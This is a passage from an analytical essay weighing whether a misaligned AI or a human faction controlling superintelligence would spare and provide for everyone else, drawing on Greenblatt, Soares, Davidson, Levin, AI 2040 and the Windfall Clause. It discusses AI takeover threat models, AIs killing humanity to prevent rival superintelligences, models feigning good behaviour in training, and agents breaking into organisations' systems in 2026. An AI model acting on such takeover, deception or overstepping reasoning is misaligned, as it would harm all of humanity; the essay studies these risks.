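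The law of comparative advantage compares ways of using workers who are already there. It doesn't cover whether feeding them is worthwhile. Crops turn at most about 1% of sunlight into food, so one person's diet takes about 10 kilowatts of light. Solar panels that turned a fifth of that light into electricity could run about 50 digital minds, on Nick Bostrom's figure of 40 watts each. For feeding a person to be worthwhile, that person would have to be worth more to the AI than all 50. America had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, although a horse could still pull a cart as well as ever. Most of those that remain are kept because people like them.

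Soares adds that people who had just built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first. He suspects killing them would be easier than guarding forever against a rival.

### When slight care is too small

Keeping people alive would mainly slow an AI down, just as sparing Earth would slow down human controllers. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimated that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's industrial growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI could grow at full speed until it could build shelters, move everyone into them, and then continue growing even if the rest of the planet became uninhabitable. He estimated the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AI would eventually reach. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take only about a trillionth.

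A billionth of the AI's goodwill seems to be enough, but a reader of Greenblatt's notes pointed out that valuing something slightly doesn't mean spending a small share of your resources on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. Similarly, an AI that valued Earth slightly might put each block of resources to the use it valued most and never spend any on Earth.

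We can use Toby Ord's figures to estimate how much a patient AI with a scope-sensitive goal would have to care about people to spare them. A month's delay puts about a quarter of a galaxy permanently out of reach. At a hundred billion stars to a galaxy, that is 25 billion stars, or about three for every person alive. If the AI valued each star equally, it would accept the delay to spare humanity only if one human life mattered more to it than everything it could do with three stars. For a year's delay, the threshold would be 36 stars.

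One worked example fails this test. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* imagined an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. Killing everyone would lose it about eight billion points, far more than the solar system is worth to it. But a delay of a quarter of an hour would lose it even more, so it would still kill everyone if sparing them caused that much delay. The reader also pointed out that if such an AI did spare people, it would give them only what they needed to stay alive and perhaps be happy.

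Greenblatt replied to the point about peaches that he defined slight care differently, as caring enough to give up a billionth of one's resources even after learning how vast those resources are. People often behave this way, and he thinks even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critics answered that people behave this way because they have no feel for large numbers, a limitation a superintelligence need not share. He thought it plausible, though not certain, that a superintelligence's preferences wouldn't simply be a sum over how matter ends up arranged.

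This is the difference between a controller who gives a fixed share of its resources and one who gives a fixed amount. We are at least familiar with humans who give a fixed share. Nobody has seen how an AI would behave with a galaxy to spare, so there is much less reason to assume it would do the same.

Greenblatt lists other ways an AI's slight care for humans could fail to help them. Several AIs might be in an industrial race, which would reduce their generosity as it would among human factions. An AI might also never get round to helping. People and organisations hardly ever do a good job of tiny priorities that need few resources but are unlike the rest of their work. He thinks an AI in the middle of a huge building programme might do better, and that this failure is plausible but unlikely.

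### Paying an AI to spare people

An AI with no concern for people might still keep them alive if someone else would reward it for doing so. In the simplest version of this argument, the AI expects to meet aliens one day. Some of them might care what happened to the species that built the AI, and might offer it something in return for having spared that species.

A stranger version of the argument relies on acausal trade, in which parties who can never meet each do what the other would want because they predict that the other will do the same. Suppose there are many worlds like ours, in distant parts of the universe or in other branches of quantum reality, and humans keep control in some of them. Those humans could adopt a policy of using part of their wealth to make whatever misaligned AIs in other worlds want, but only if those AIs had spared the people there. An AI that could work out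 this policy would have a reason to spare people.

The deal can be worthwhile for misaligned AIs. Suppose humans keep control in 1% of equally rich worlds and spend a thousandth of their wealth on the deal. Each misaligned AI then gains about 1/100,000 of a world's wealth, around 600,000 times what it loses from a month's delay. With the same spending, the deal stays worthwhile as long as humans keep control in at least about one in 60 million worlds.

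Supporters compare this to insurance. Nobody yet knows whether their world will build its AI safely, so everyone has a reason to join a scheme in which the lucky worlds help the unlucky ones. Opponents reply that humanity is like a lifelong smoker trying to join a cancer insurance pool, and that careful worlds have little reason to share its risk. They also ask why anyone would spend their wealth on us when there are so many other things to care about.

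Buyers might also want something other than a living human race. Curious buyers might offer as much for a frozen copy. Some might prefer a copy of humanity as it was at the takeover to one that had spent a million years in a cramped shelter, and others might want a zoo. Greenblatt replied that it would be rather surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people would find as bad as death. He mentions in his notes that a bargain could also involve threats to harm people. The AI would also have to find this kind of reasoning convincing.

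Christiano thinks considerations like these matter more to our survival than whether the AI cares about us for our own sake. Human controllers could make the same deals but would need them less, since a faction that already cares slightly about outsiders doesn't need aliens to reward it for being kind.

### Estimates of how many would die

Greenblatt is one of the few people to have put numbers on this, though he calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. He counts people as dead if the AI drastically alters them without their consent, or scans them into a computer when they would object even after thinking about it.

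| Cause of death, if a misaligned AI takes over | Chance that it kills everyone | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth after the takeover | 15% | About 30% of people on average |
| An AI that wants people dead or drastically changed | 4% | An 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people on average, if growth doesn't kill everyone |
| All of these | About 25% | About 50% of people on average |

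His estimate for industrial growth starts from an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from its own preferences or from trade. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, which leaves about 70%. He then adjusts for the chance, perhaps 30%, that the motive is large, meaning that the AI would devote more than a thousandth of its resources to it. A small motive wouldn't prevent deaths from the other two causes. An AI that could win more safely by killing a billion people would need to care about them a lot to refuse, as would a human faction fighting for power.

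After readers argued with him, he became a little less optimistic. He put the chance that an AI would care about humans for its own reasons, enough to spend one ten-billionth of its resources on them, at about 35%. He put the chance that trade would give it enough reason to spare them at about 75%, if the AI accepts such trades and nobody offers it more for something else. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 84%. He agreed that they aren't, because learning that humans don't care about strangers in other worlds would make both less likely. He raised the chance that industrial growth kills more than half of humanity to about 35%.

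A reader on Redwood Research's site put the chance that a misaligned AI would care about people even a little at no more than 10% to 15%. That was made up of about 1% for preferences it learned in training, 1% for trade with humans in other branches, and 5% to 10% for aliens. The first figure is low because an AI whose developers had instilled real concern for people probably wouldn't have taken over, so a takeover is evidence that the training failed.

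Levin gave a more pessimistic reply in 2026 in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a series of short posts on LessWrong. He expects the death toll to be either small or nearly total. He argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and would then either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He compares this to a war against a genocidal enemy, where a country's army can protect most civilians until it collapses, and then the enemy can kill them very quickly. He also compares it to air crashes. Of those that kill anyone, he says, about half kill everyone on board, and only a few kill something like 40%, because few crashes involve just the right forces to do that.

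Levin gives a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He expects about 89% of people to die if a takeover happens, which follows from his figures if the first two outcomes (37% in total) are the takeovers and the second kills half of all people on average.

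His argument works well against scenarios where industry slowly crushes a population that is still armed. It is weaker if the AI has already taken complete control without a fight, because nobody is left to resist it. Greenblatt's shelters belong to that second case. Greenblatt told his readers that coups are surprisingly bloodless, since whoever is seizing power often does better by not frightening everyone. Several readers objected that a human coup leader wants people to rule over, and an AI might not.

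### Human rulers and a misaligned AI compared

| Premise | Human controllers | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the gift | Trillionths of the Sun's output. They need a living planet too, at least at first | The same energy, plus perhaps a month or a year of delay. Machines don't need air or oceans |
| Whether they care at all | Probably: about 64% of people gave something in dictator games, though people who seize power may be worse | Disputed: guesses run from about 1% to about 50% |
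| What the care is for | People as people, though possibly not all of them | Perhaps something that only resembles human welfare |
| Malice and rank | A serious risk: revenge, cruelty, enjoyment of being above others | Less likely, but training might leave odd preferences about people |
| Fear | Outsiders might revolt, and controllers can make them comfortable and take away their freedom | People might build a rival superintelligence, and killing them could be the easiest protection |
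| Rival uses of the resources | Limited wants for most people, unlimited for some | Unlimited wants may be the usual case |

Human controllers and a misaligned AI differ least in the share of their resources that kindness would take. If needing only a small share were enough to protect people, it would protect them from almost any AI as well, and Yudkowsky is right that it isn't enough. Human controllers would bring outsiders one accidental benefit. As long as they have bodies and like walking outdoors, they will keep the air breathable for their own sake, and everyone else will breathe it too, whereas an AI would have to decide to keep it breathable for us.

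The two cases differ more in the rows on care. Someone can consistently think that human controllers would probably be generous and that a misaligned AI probably wouldn't, because we have plenty of evidence that people care slightly about strangers and hardly any about what an AI would care about after a takeover. Human care also tends to be directed at the right thing. A dictator who decides to be nice to people will nearly always take that to mean something like food, health, company and being left alone, without having to work out from first principles what a person is.

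But a human who can love people as people can also hate them. An AI with odd goals has no personal enemies, no ethnic grudges, and no wish to humiliate a rival's family. It also gains no status by keeping humans poor, since it would hardly compare itself with them. An AI would most likely fail by killing everyone incidentally or by caring about the wrong thing. A human ruler is less likely to kill everyone and more likely to spare most people while deliberately tormenting a few million.

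Even an AI that cared about people in the right way might leave them in much the same position as the outsiders under a generous faction. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* considers this likely if AI development continues on its current course. People would have an excellent quality of life within a small allotment of matter, but would never control most of the universe. One reader thought this balance very fragile, because people would die out if the AI valued them slightly less and would get a real share of power if it valued them slightly more.

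### Davidson's case that AI takeover might be less bad

In an earlier interview, Tom Davidson worried about small groups using AI to seize power. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough note published in January and updated in May, Davidson (2025) compares that danger with takeover by the AI itself and leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad.

He first argues that today's AI systems are, on average, nicer, more patient, more honest and more selfless than people. Evolution favoured selfishness and cruelty whenever they helped our ancestors reproduce, and people keep learning as adults that they can get away with things. Developers try to reward only good behaviour, and they can monitor what a system does, and to some extent what it thinks, far more closely than parents can monitor a child.

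But an average AI wouldn't seize power, and neither would an average person, so the comparison should be between those that would. He draws two bell curves for how good each side's values might be. The curve for AI has a better average but is much wider, since we know so little about what future systems will want. If only minds with values below some level take over, the AIs in that group could be worse than the humans. However, he adds that whether a mind seizes power depends less on how good its final goals are than on whether it respects law, property and other people's freedom. Training could make an AI care about good things without instilling that restraint.

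He also expects the people who take over to be unusually self-obsessed, manipulative and callous, and thinks they are more likely than an AI to be sadistic or vengeful. He allows that some of this might fade once they had power. He puts a lot of weight on competence too. A human might make an enormous mistake, for example in handling threats, that an AI clever enough to take over would avoid, although a human who listened to AI advice could avoid it as well.

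His most important caveat is that future agents may be trained mostly by rewarding them for finishing tasks in automated environments. That would instil drives such as making steady progress, using resources well, and doing nothing the task doesn't require. An AI that took over with mainly those drives might turn the universe into something with almost no value to anyone. He still expects some kindness from the rest of the training to survive.

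Replies on LessWrong focused on this. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, thought Davidson's view might be right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard, and he expected newer training methods to make alignment harder. Another commenter argued that an AI clever enough to plan a takeover would behave perfectly in training whatever it wanted, so good behaviour is little evidence of its goals. A third thought that a friendly chatbot is a character that the underlying system plays and might drop. Someone else asked what it would mean for a role to be false if the system kept to it in every situation. But nobody has yet tested whether a system would keep to it while holding all the power.

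Several commenters preferred human rulers because hardly any competent human wants humanity to die out. They argued that people want love, obedience, admiration or fear from other people. One added that a terrible regime might eventually change as long as people exist, but humanity can't recover from extinction. Others objected that a dictator who could have AI companions funnier and more devoted than any human might not miss the rest of us, and that Hitler, without any practical limits, might have killed nearly everyone.

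One commenter suggested that dictators have terrible plans for their neighbours but few have strong feelings about other galaxies, so most of the universe might turn out fine under one. A dictator would have strong feelings about people on Earth, though, and if he held grudges, he could be worse for them than an indifferent AI that left them alive.

Davidson described AI systems as humble and cooperative at the start of 2025, when he was writing mostly about models that answer questions. In 2026, AI agents under test broke into the computer systems of real organisations. These incidents show that a system that is pleasant in conversation may still disregard other people's property when it has a task to finish, which is close to what his caveat about training predicts. But they don't show whether an agent would spare those people once it needed nothing from them. They are evidence about restraint,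 and Davidson had already argued that restraint can fail while care for people survives.

Levin's account of AI misbehaviour is less comforting. When AI systems defy people today, he writes, they have usually slipped into a hallucinating, psychotic or openly malicious persona. If that continued in far more capable systems, some takeovers would come from AIs in such a state rather than from a patient AI weighing a month's delay against eight billion lives. He imagines an AI whose physics experiment upsets its picture of the world so badly that it sets out to kill everyone, even at great risk to itself. Such an AI would try to kill us however little it would lose by sparing us.

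## What a gift leaves out, and promises made in advance

Even if every premise of the argument is true, and each of the 8.3 billion outsiders has a fine house, superb medicine and 100 kilowatts of power, they would still live at the discretion of people they couldn't influence, replace or escape.

### Comfort without a say

80,000 Hours gives three reasons for hope about this outcome under the heading "The future might still be all right". The first two are material abundance and the weaker motive that secure rulers have for brutality. The third is that the people who end up in charge might really want to improve the world. Perhaps reaching such a position takes unusual competence, or perhaps they took power reluctantly because others were racing to build unsafe AI.

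Anyone in the race can claim that last motive. In *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues guess at why the heads of the leading AI companies keep going, although they understand that a tiny group could end up controlling the world's only superintelligences. Each may think he is the lesser evil and would use the power responsibly, unlike Xi Jinping or a rival chief executive, but they can't all be right about their rivals.

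80,000 Hours puts little weight on its own reasons for hope. It argues that even well-meaning rulers would have no incentive to stay that way once they were secure, and would be tempted to backtrack whenever other people's interests became inconvenient. Even if they stayed kind, most people would have no political power, which some philosophers consider bad in itself, and fewer ways of living would survive. The rulers might also never question their own beliefs. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. It accepts that rulers who wanted to find out what is right might reflect more than a divided world would, but they would have only their own experience to draw on.

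The philosopher Philip Pettit explains in *Republicanism* (1997) why dependence matters even if the rulers never change their minds. On his account, people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their lives at will. A slave with a gentle master isn't free, because the master could stop being gentle tomorrow, and a sensible slave will work hard to keep him in a good mood.

Many people seem willing to live with some dependence. About nine in ten residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreigners who can't vote there, and many of them left democracies for better pay and lower taxes. But they can go home if the government turns against them. Their choice shows that people will give up a say in government when they can leave, but outsiders under a faction that ruled everywhere would have nowhere to go.

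Having a say in government also protects people's comfort. The economist Amartya Sen argued that famines don't happen in working democracies with a free press, because newspapers report hunger early and voters punish governments that ignore it. A superintelligence could do the newspapers' job by telling the controllers at once if anyone was going hungry, but no one could punish the controllers for ignoring it.

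### How long the gift would last

The gift could end because the controllers changed their minds, or because a successor or a rival inside the group took over and didn't care. If the chance of it ending were 1% a year, the gift would have about a 37% chance of lasting a century. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.07%. Hardly any government has lasted that long in one form, and outsiders with very good medicine might live long enough to see the gift end.

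Controllers who spent a trillionth of their resources on the gift would at least never need to cut it to save money, as governments often do with payments when they are short of money. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly share of its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016, after oil revenue had fallen, the governor cut the payment from about $2,050 to about $1,020, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the full amount.

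The controllers might still use the income they give out to punish people. A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that, once people had no labour to withhold, nothing would stop a government from halving the income of anyone it considered insufficiently loyal to the ideology of the day. The controllers could do this to a million people while the other 8.3 billion still lived lavishly. Outsiders who knew it could happen to them would be careful about what they said.

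80,000 Hours adds that human dictators die, but a government run by AI systems might preserve a dictator's values for ever. This would make a generous ruler's gift much safer, since the system would keep giving after the ruler died. It would also make the ruler's mistakes permanent, including the choice of who received nothing.

Outsiders would also have little chance of joining the controllers. Even if the controllers let outsiders invest, and an outsider's wealth somehow gained 1% on theirs every year, closing a gap of 80 billion to one would take about 2,500 years. Most people would probably be content without becoming that rich, but they would depend on the same few people, or those people's chosen heirs, for as long as they lived.

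### The poorest people in a rich universe

The outsiders' position would be much better if they kept their political rights and were merely far poorer than the richest. *AI 2040* led to a dispute about whether that would be acceptable. AI Futures Project presents its plan as a recommendation, not a prediction, and calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". Under the plan, America and China agree to develop AI slowly and openly, and to delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2040*, summarises the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Everyone receives a "citizen's dividend", which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for an extreme fall in prices. AI systems whose goals reliably match those of humans then take final control over things like nuclear weapons, while human governments go on making ordinary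 policy.

The scenario's epilogue and its supplement on space cover the rest of the universe. Alexander says the team kept this material out of the main text because they worried that discussing galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington. In the scenario, people receive claims to resources in space, which they can sell for assets on Earth, so those who were rich before the transition end up owning much more of the universe than everybody else. This inequality is permanent, but the poorest are still rich by the standards of 2026.

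*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a critique posted on LessWrong the same month, objects only to that part. The critic thinks the scenario would be better than at least 95% of the futures we might get, and would feel lucky to live in it, but doesn't think anyone should call a permanent underclass acceptable.

The critic's main argument is that more resources allow a longer life. People soon tire of extra mansions, but a mind running on a computer needs energy for every year it exists. A thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so their owner could live about a thousand times as long. The critic concludes that the owner of a single galaxy is "permanently sentenced to die roughly 1000x sooner" because of how wealth happened to be distributed when AI arrived.

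If energy is the only limit, the fuel of a galaxy with a hundred billion stars, burned slowly, would supply one person with a megawatt for about 4 × 10⁴¹ years, and a thousand galaxies would supply it for 4 × 10⁴⁴ years. But nobody knows whether matter lasts that long. Experiments show only that protons, which make up much of ordinary matter, survive for more than about 10³⁴ years on average. If they decay soon after that, one person using a megawatt would get through the fuel of only a few thousand stars before the rest was gone. The owner of a thousand galaxies could still use the fuel earlier to run a bigger or faster mind, which would give them more thought and experience but not more years. People who kept their biological brains wouldn't gain this, because those brains can't run faster on more power.

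The factor of a thousand also overstates what the poorest lose through inequality. About 20 billion galaxies are still within reach, or about 2.4 for each of 8.3 billion people, so someone with one galaxy would live 2.4 times as long under equal shares. The critic's argument is much stronger for people who sell their claims and end up with hardly anything beyond Earth.

People can also disagree about what the extra years are worth. If every year counts equally, the person with one galaxy gets a tenth of a percent of what the person with a thousand gets. If each tenfold increase counts equally, going from an 80-year life to one galaxy's worth takes nearly forty tenfold increases, and going from one galaxy to a thousand takes three more. One galaxy then adds about 93% as much value to an ordinary life as a thousand galaxies would. Defenders of the epilogue can reasonably say that a life of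 10⁴¹ healthy years is immensely long and good, and that the person living it has little to complain about.

Part of the disagreement is about memory. A mind that can remember only a few thousand years would eventually forget everything it once cared about, so its distant future might matter to it about as much as the lives of remote descendants. A bigger memory would solve this but takes resources, so a person with a thousand galaxies would again be better off than someone with far fewer.

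Anyone who accepts the critic's view should worry far more about the cheap-kindness argument than about *AI 2040*. An equal share of all the starlight within reach would be about 5 × 10³⁶ watts per person, roughly 5 × 10³¹ times what an outsider on 100 kilowatts would have. But the outsider could still run a digital mind at 40 watts for the roughly five billion years the Sun has left, using less than 0.1% of that power.

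The controllers could easily give much more. If they owned every reachable galaxy, giving each outsider a star would take about four trillionths of their stars. That share is nearly as small as the one needed to give each outsider 100 kilowatts if the controllers owned only the solar system. So a ruler who gave a fixed share of everything could give outsiders extremely long lives. A ruler who stopped at what seemed a comfortable amount would probably give them only power, food and a house.

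The critic also argues that people in rich countries still die of poverty, because they ration medicine or sleep on the street, and expects something similar after AI. These deaths are partly due to the high cost of medical care and housing, which machines should make cheaper. But some rich countries could already afford to prevent most of these deaths, so wealth alone isn't enough.

The critic also argues that if people believe everyone will keep whatever they own when AI arrives, they have a reason to grab as much as possible first, even if that means fighting safety measures that would delay their gains. The supplement on space also notes this danger, and the epilogue would set aside 10% of resources to reward people who had behaved altruistically. The critic thinks people would game the reward, and calls it one of the least likely parts of the piece.

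A commenter on the critique was more hopeful about politics. People usually defend inequality by saying that it rewards talent and hard work or keeps markets functioning. Neither defence would make sense once machines did all the work, so voters might demand much more redistribution. That could well happen in the world of *AI 2040*, where voters still matter, but it wouldn't help people ruled by a faction that could ignore them.

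### Pledges and the Windfall Clause

If we can't rely on the future controllers of superintelligence to be kind, they could try to bind themselves now, while courts, governments and rivals can still hold them to a promise. But a promise depends on someone being able to punish whoever breaks it, and sometimes even that isn't enough. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty reserving the Black Hills for the Sioux. After gold was found there, Congress took the land in 1877. The Sioux could appeal to independent courts, yet it took until 1980 for the Supreme Court to uphold an award of about $105 million in compensation. They refused the money because they wanted the land.

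Founders' pledges are weaker than treaties. The Giving Pledge is, by its own description, a moral commitment and not a legal contract, so nobody can sue a billionaire who ignores it. A founder who wanted to be bound could give the shares away now. Chuck Feeney did this in 1984, when he secretly transferred almost all his stake in a chain of duty-free shops to a foundation. After a takeover, a foundation given such shares would need a court to protect its property, but before then it could vote the shares against the people planning the takeover.

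*The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 report by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, published by Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a way to bind a whole company to a promise. Long before it is rich, the company signs a contract to donate a large part of any profits so big that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could explain them. Signing costs almost nothing at the time, since such profits are unlikely and far away.

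One schedule in the report works like income tax. The company gives nothing from profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the part between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If its profits were 1% of world output, it would give about $11 billion at today's prices, or a little over a dollar for each person alive. If its profits were nearly all of world output, it would give about 47%, which would be enough for everyone else to have ten times today's average income once the world economy had grown about 21-fold. On paper, the clause would do far more for outsiders than slight altruism, and sooner.

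No leading AI company appears to have signed one. The nearest thing was OpenAI's 2019 profit cap, which limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in, with everything above the limits going to the non-profit that controlled the company. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The non-profit received about 26% of the company and a right to more if the company's value rose enough. That stake could still pay for lavish lives for everyone if superintelligence made OpenAI rich enough and the non-profit chose to spend it that way, but OpenAI changed the promise before there was any windfall to share.

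The attorneys general of California and Delaware could demand concessions before OpenAI made that change because the state was still stronger than the company. A faction that controlled the government could tell them to drop the case. It might not need to break a Windfall Clause either, because the clause applies to a company's profits. The faction could spend the company's revenue on research so that it reported hardly any profit, or take what it wanted through the state and leave the company poor.

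### Shares, and whether property would last

Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* suggests spreading ownership more widely by having people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies building advanced AI. One commenter, who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, objected that this would legitimise founders and early investors owning a large part of the future. Later buyers would also pay whatever price the early ones asked.

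Shares can give their owners little control over a company. Mark Zuckerberg owns only about an eighth of Meta's shares but has most of the votes, because his shares carry extra votes. Giving billions of people ordinary shares might therefore give them a claim on the profits without any power to stop a takeover.

The claim itself might not survive either. *On Owning Galaxies* ridicules the idea that people will soon exchange OpenAI shares for moons, and calls it a failure of imagination about what superintelligence would change. In the comments, Alexander agrees that property rights might disappear, but defends considering a scenario where they survive. If AI is misaligned, he argues, nobody gets anything. An AI devoted to the moral good might redistribute all wealth, but that would be very hard to build, and companies have no reason to try. He sees a strong possibility in between, where an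 AI follows its developer's written specification in the spirit the company intended, as current systems more or less do. Such an AI would presumably keep respecting the law, including people's ownership of their shares.

Alexander's most reassuring argument for people with savings depends on nobody rewriting the specification, and he gave reasons to think a chief executive would find that difficult. It therefore supports property rights only while no faction has won. People would need the protection most after a faction wins, but by then the AI follows the faction's wishes, and people keep their shares only if the faction wants them to.

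*Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel's essay, questions whether property rights will last even on Earth under normal conditions, let alone over galaxies. It also argues that, without any dictator, AIs will end up owning everything if they can own property, because they will be the best investors.

LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) uses history to argue the opposite. Marx correctly saw that industry was pushing wages down and concentrating capital and power, but he wrongly predicted a crisis. The early industrial countries had property rights, freedom of contract and increasingly democratic government, which steered them away from the worst outcomes. Wages are now far higher than in his day, and power is more widely spread.

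That history is some reason to keep those institutions, but workers were able to use them partly because employers and armies needed workers. In countries where the ruler needs less from his subjects, even the rich have struggled to keep their property. In November 2017 the Saudi authorities detained hundreds of princes, officials and businessmen, many of them in the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh. The authorities later said the detainees had handed over assets worth more than $100 billion. Some of the detainees may have been corrupt, as the government claimed, but no independent court determined which of them were.

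Property would be safer if several groups had powerful AI and none could defeat the others. Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten that nobody could then gather a coalition strong enough to overthrow the government, and the normal rules of democracy would still apply. Outsiders could sue a controller who broke a promise.

### Space claims that nobody can sell

The critic of *AI 2040* wants everyone to receive a share of space that they can't sell, borrow against or lease for a thousand years. The law already stops people from selling their organs, and Americans can't sign away their future Social Security payments. The critic compares the tradable claims in *AI 2040*'s epilogue to Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply. Within a decade, a few men controlled the companies.

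The comparison doesn't quite fit the world of *AI 2040*. Many Russians sold because they were poor, whereas somebody with a dividend of $1.6 million a year can afford to wait. A commenter on *AI 2040* doubted that there would be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. The world's wealth today comes to only about $60,000 per person, so even buyers who spent everything couldn't offer much for a galaxy. But outsiders who had just lost their wages, several years before the economy could support them, would be in the Russians' position, and a family that needed food would sell its galaxy for a year's groceries.

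A ban on sales protects people from bad bargains but not from the government that made the ban. In 1887 the United States began dividing tribal land into plots for individual Native American families, who could not sell them for 25 years. In 1906 Congress allowed officials to lift the restriction early, and many owners soon lost their plots to buyers or tax collectors. These losses, together with the government's sale of land it called surplus, cut Native American holdings from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million by 1934.

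The critic also suggests leaving most of space unallocated. People would divide everything within 1,000 light years now, and later generations would decide who received each further shell. That first region contains roughly ten million stars, about one for every 800 people, so nearly everything would remain open to later and perhaps wiser decisions. One commenter warned that people could win later rounds by copying themselves. The critic would count all of a person's copies as one claimant, which helps, though people might still raise enormous families to vote their way. A faction that held all the power could also cancel the later rounds and keep the rest.

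Existing space law is too weak to prevent that. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory beyond Earth, but any country can leave it with a year's notice. *Star Wars*, from the left-wing think tank Common Wealth, describes a dispute over whether the ban also covers private owners and material that has already been mined. American law has let citizens own what they mine in space since 2015. *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation* (2026) reports that the president has also proclaimed Americans' right to settle the solar system under their own country's laws, although the declaration came with no money or new programmes. Forethought warns that whoever first seized the solar system's unclaimed resources could turn a temporary lead into permanent superiority.

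### Machines that keep the promise

A promise could outlast the courts if a machine enforced it. The supplement to *AI 2040* suggests putting a superintelligence on every spacecraft sent to settle another star, to stop the settlers from taking other people's resources. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) gives two reasons why the superintelligence would have to travel with them. News of a conquest could take millions of years to reach the neighbours, and the neighbours might prefer not to intervene. The guard would therefore need to be stronger than anyone in the colony, and would watch large factories and computers closely enough to prevent an attack. Otherwise it would leave people to govern themselves, though it could also enforce contracts between distant parties and perhaps collect taxes.

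Forethought lists serious drawbacks. A bad set of rules could become permanent, and if every guard had the same fault, nobody could overpower them. Giving the guards different designs would avoid a shared fault, but would make it more likely that at least one failed. Some people would also reject so much surveillance on principle. Forethought says we shouldn't trust any present government with this power. It says it would probably oppose the idea itself without a guarantee that the guards would enforce only a narrow code.

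That code covers property rights, preventing anyone from destroying the universe, and preventing enormous amounts of suffering. It doesn't guarantee anyone an income, so guards that followed it perfectly would protect a controller's galaxies and let outsiders starve. To protect outsiders, the code would have to treat their share as property that nobody could take back. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, people also asked for a right to leave a settlement, because they thought rules against slavery and torture wouldn't be enough. They weren't sure how to define even those. One of the scenario's authors replied that AIs would probably be able to answer nearly all such questions, but conceded that building AIs with that much philosophical skill might be very difficult.

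The same method could work on Earth. A country could train its AI systems to obey the law no matter who gives the orders, and 80,000 Hours recommends this along with audits to find systems secretly loyal to one person. Alexander says that in the world of *AI 2040*, an aligned AI would control the nuclear missiles and would refuse to launch them for somebody attempting a coup.

A faction on its way to total control has strong reasons not to install such a system, and one that has already won could remove it. People would have to build it while several groups still had the power to insist on it, and make sure that no single group could change it later. If that worked, the richest people could still own most of the world, but they would not control superintelligence in the sense meant in the cheap-kindness argument, because it would refuse an order to stop paying everyone else.
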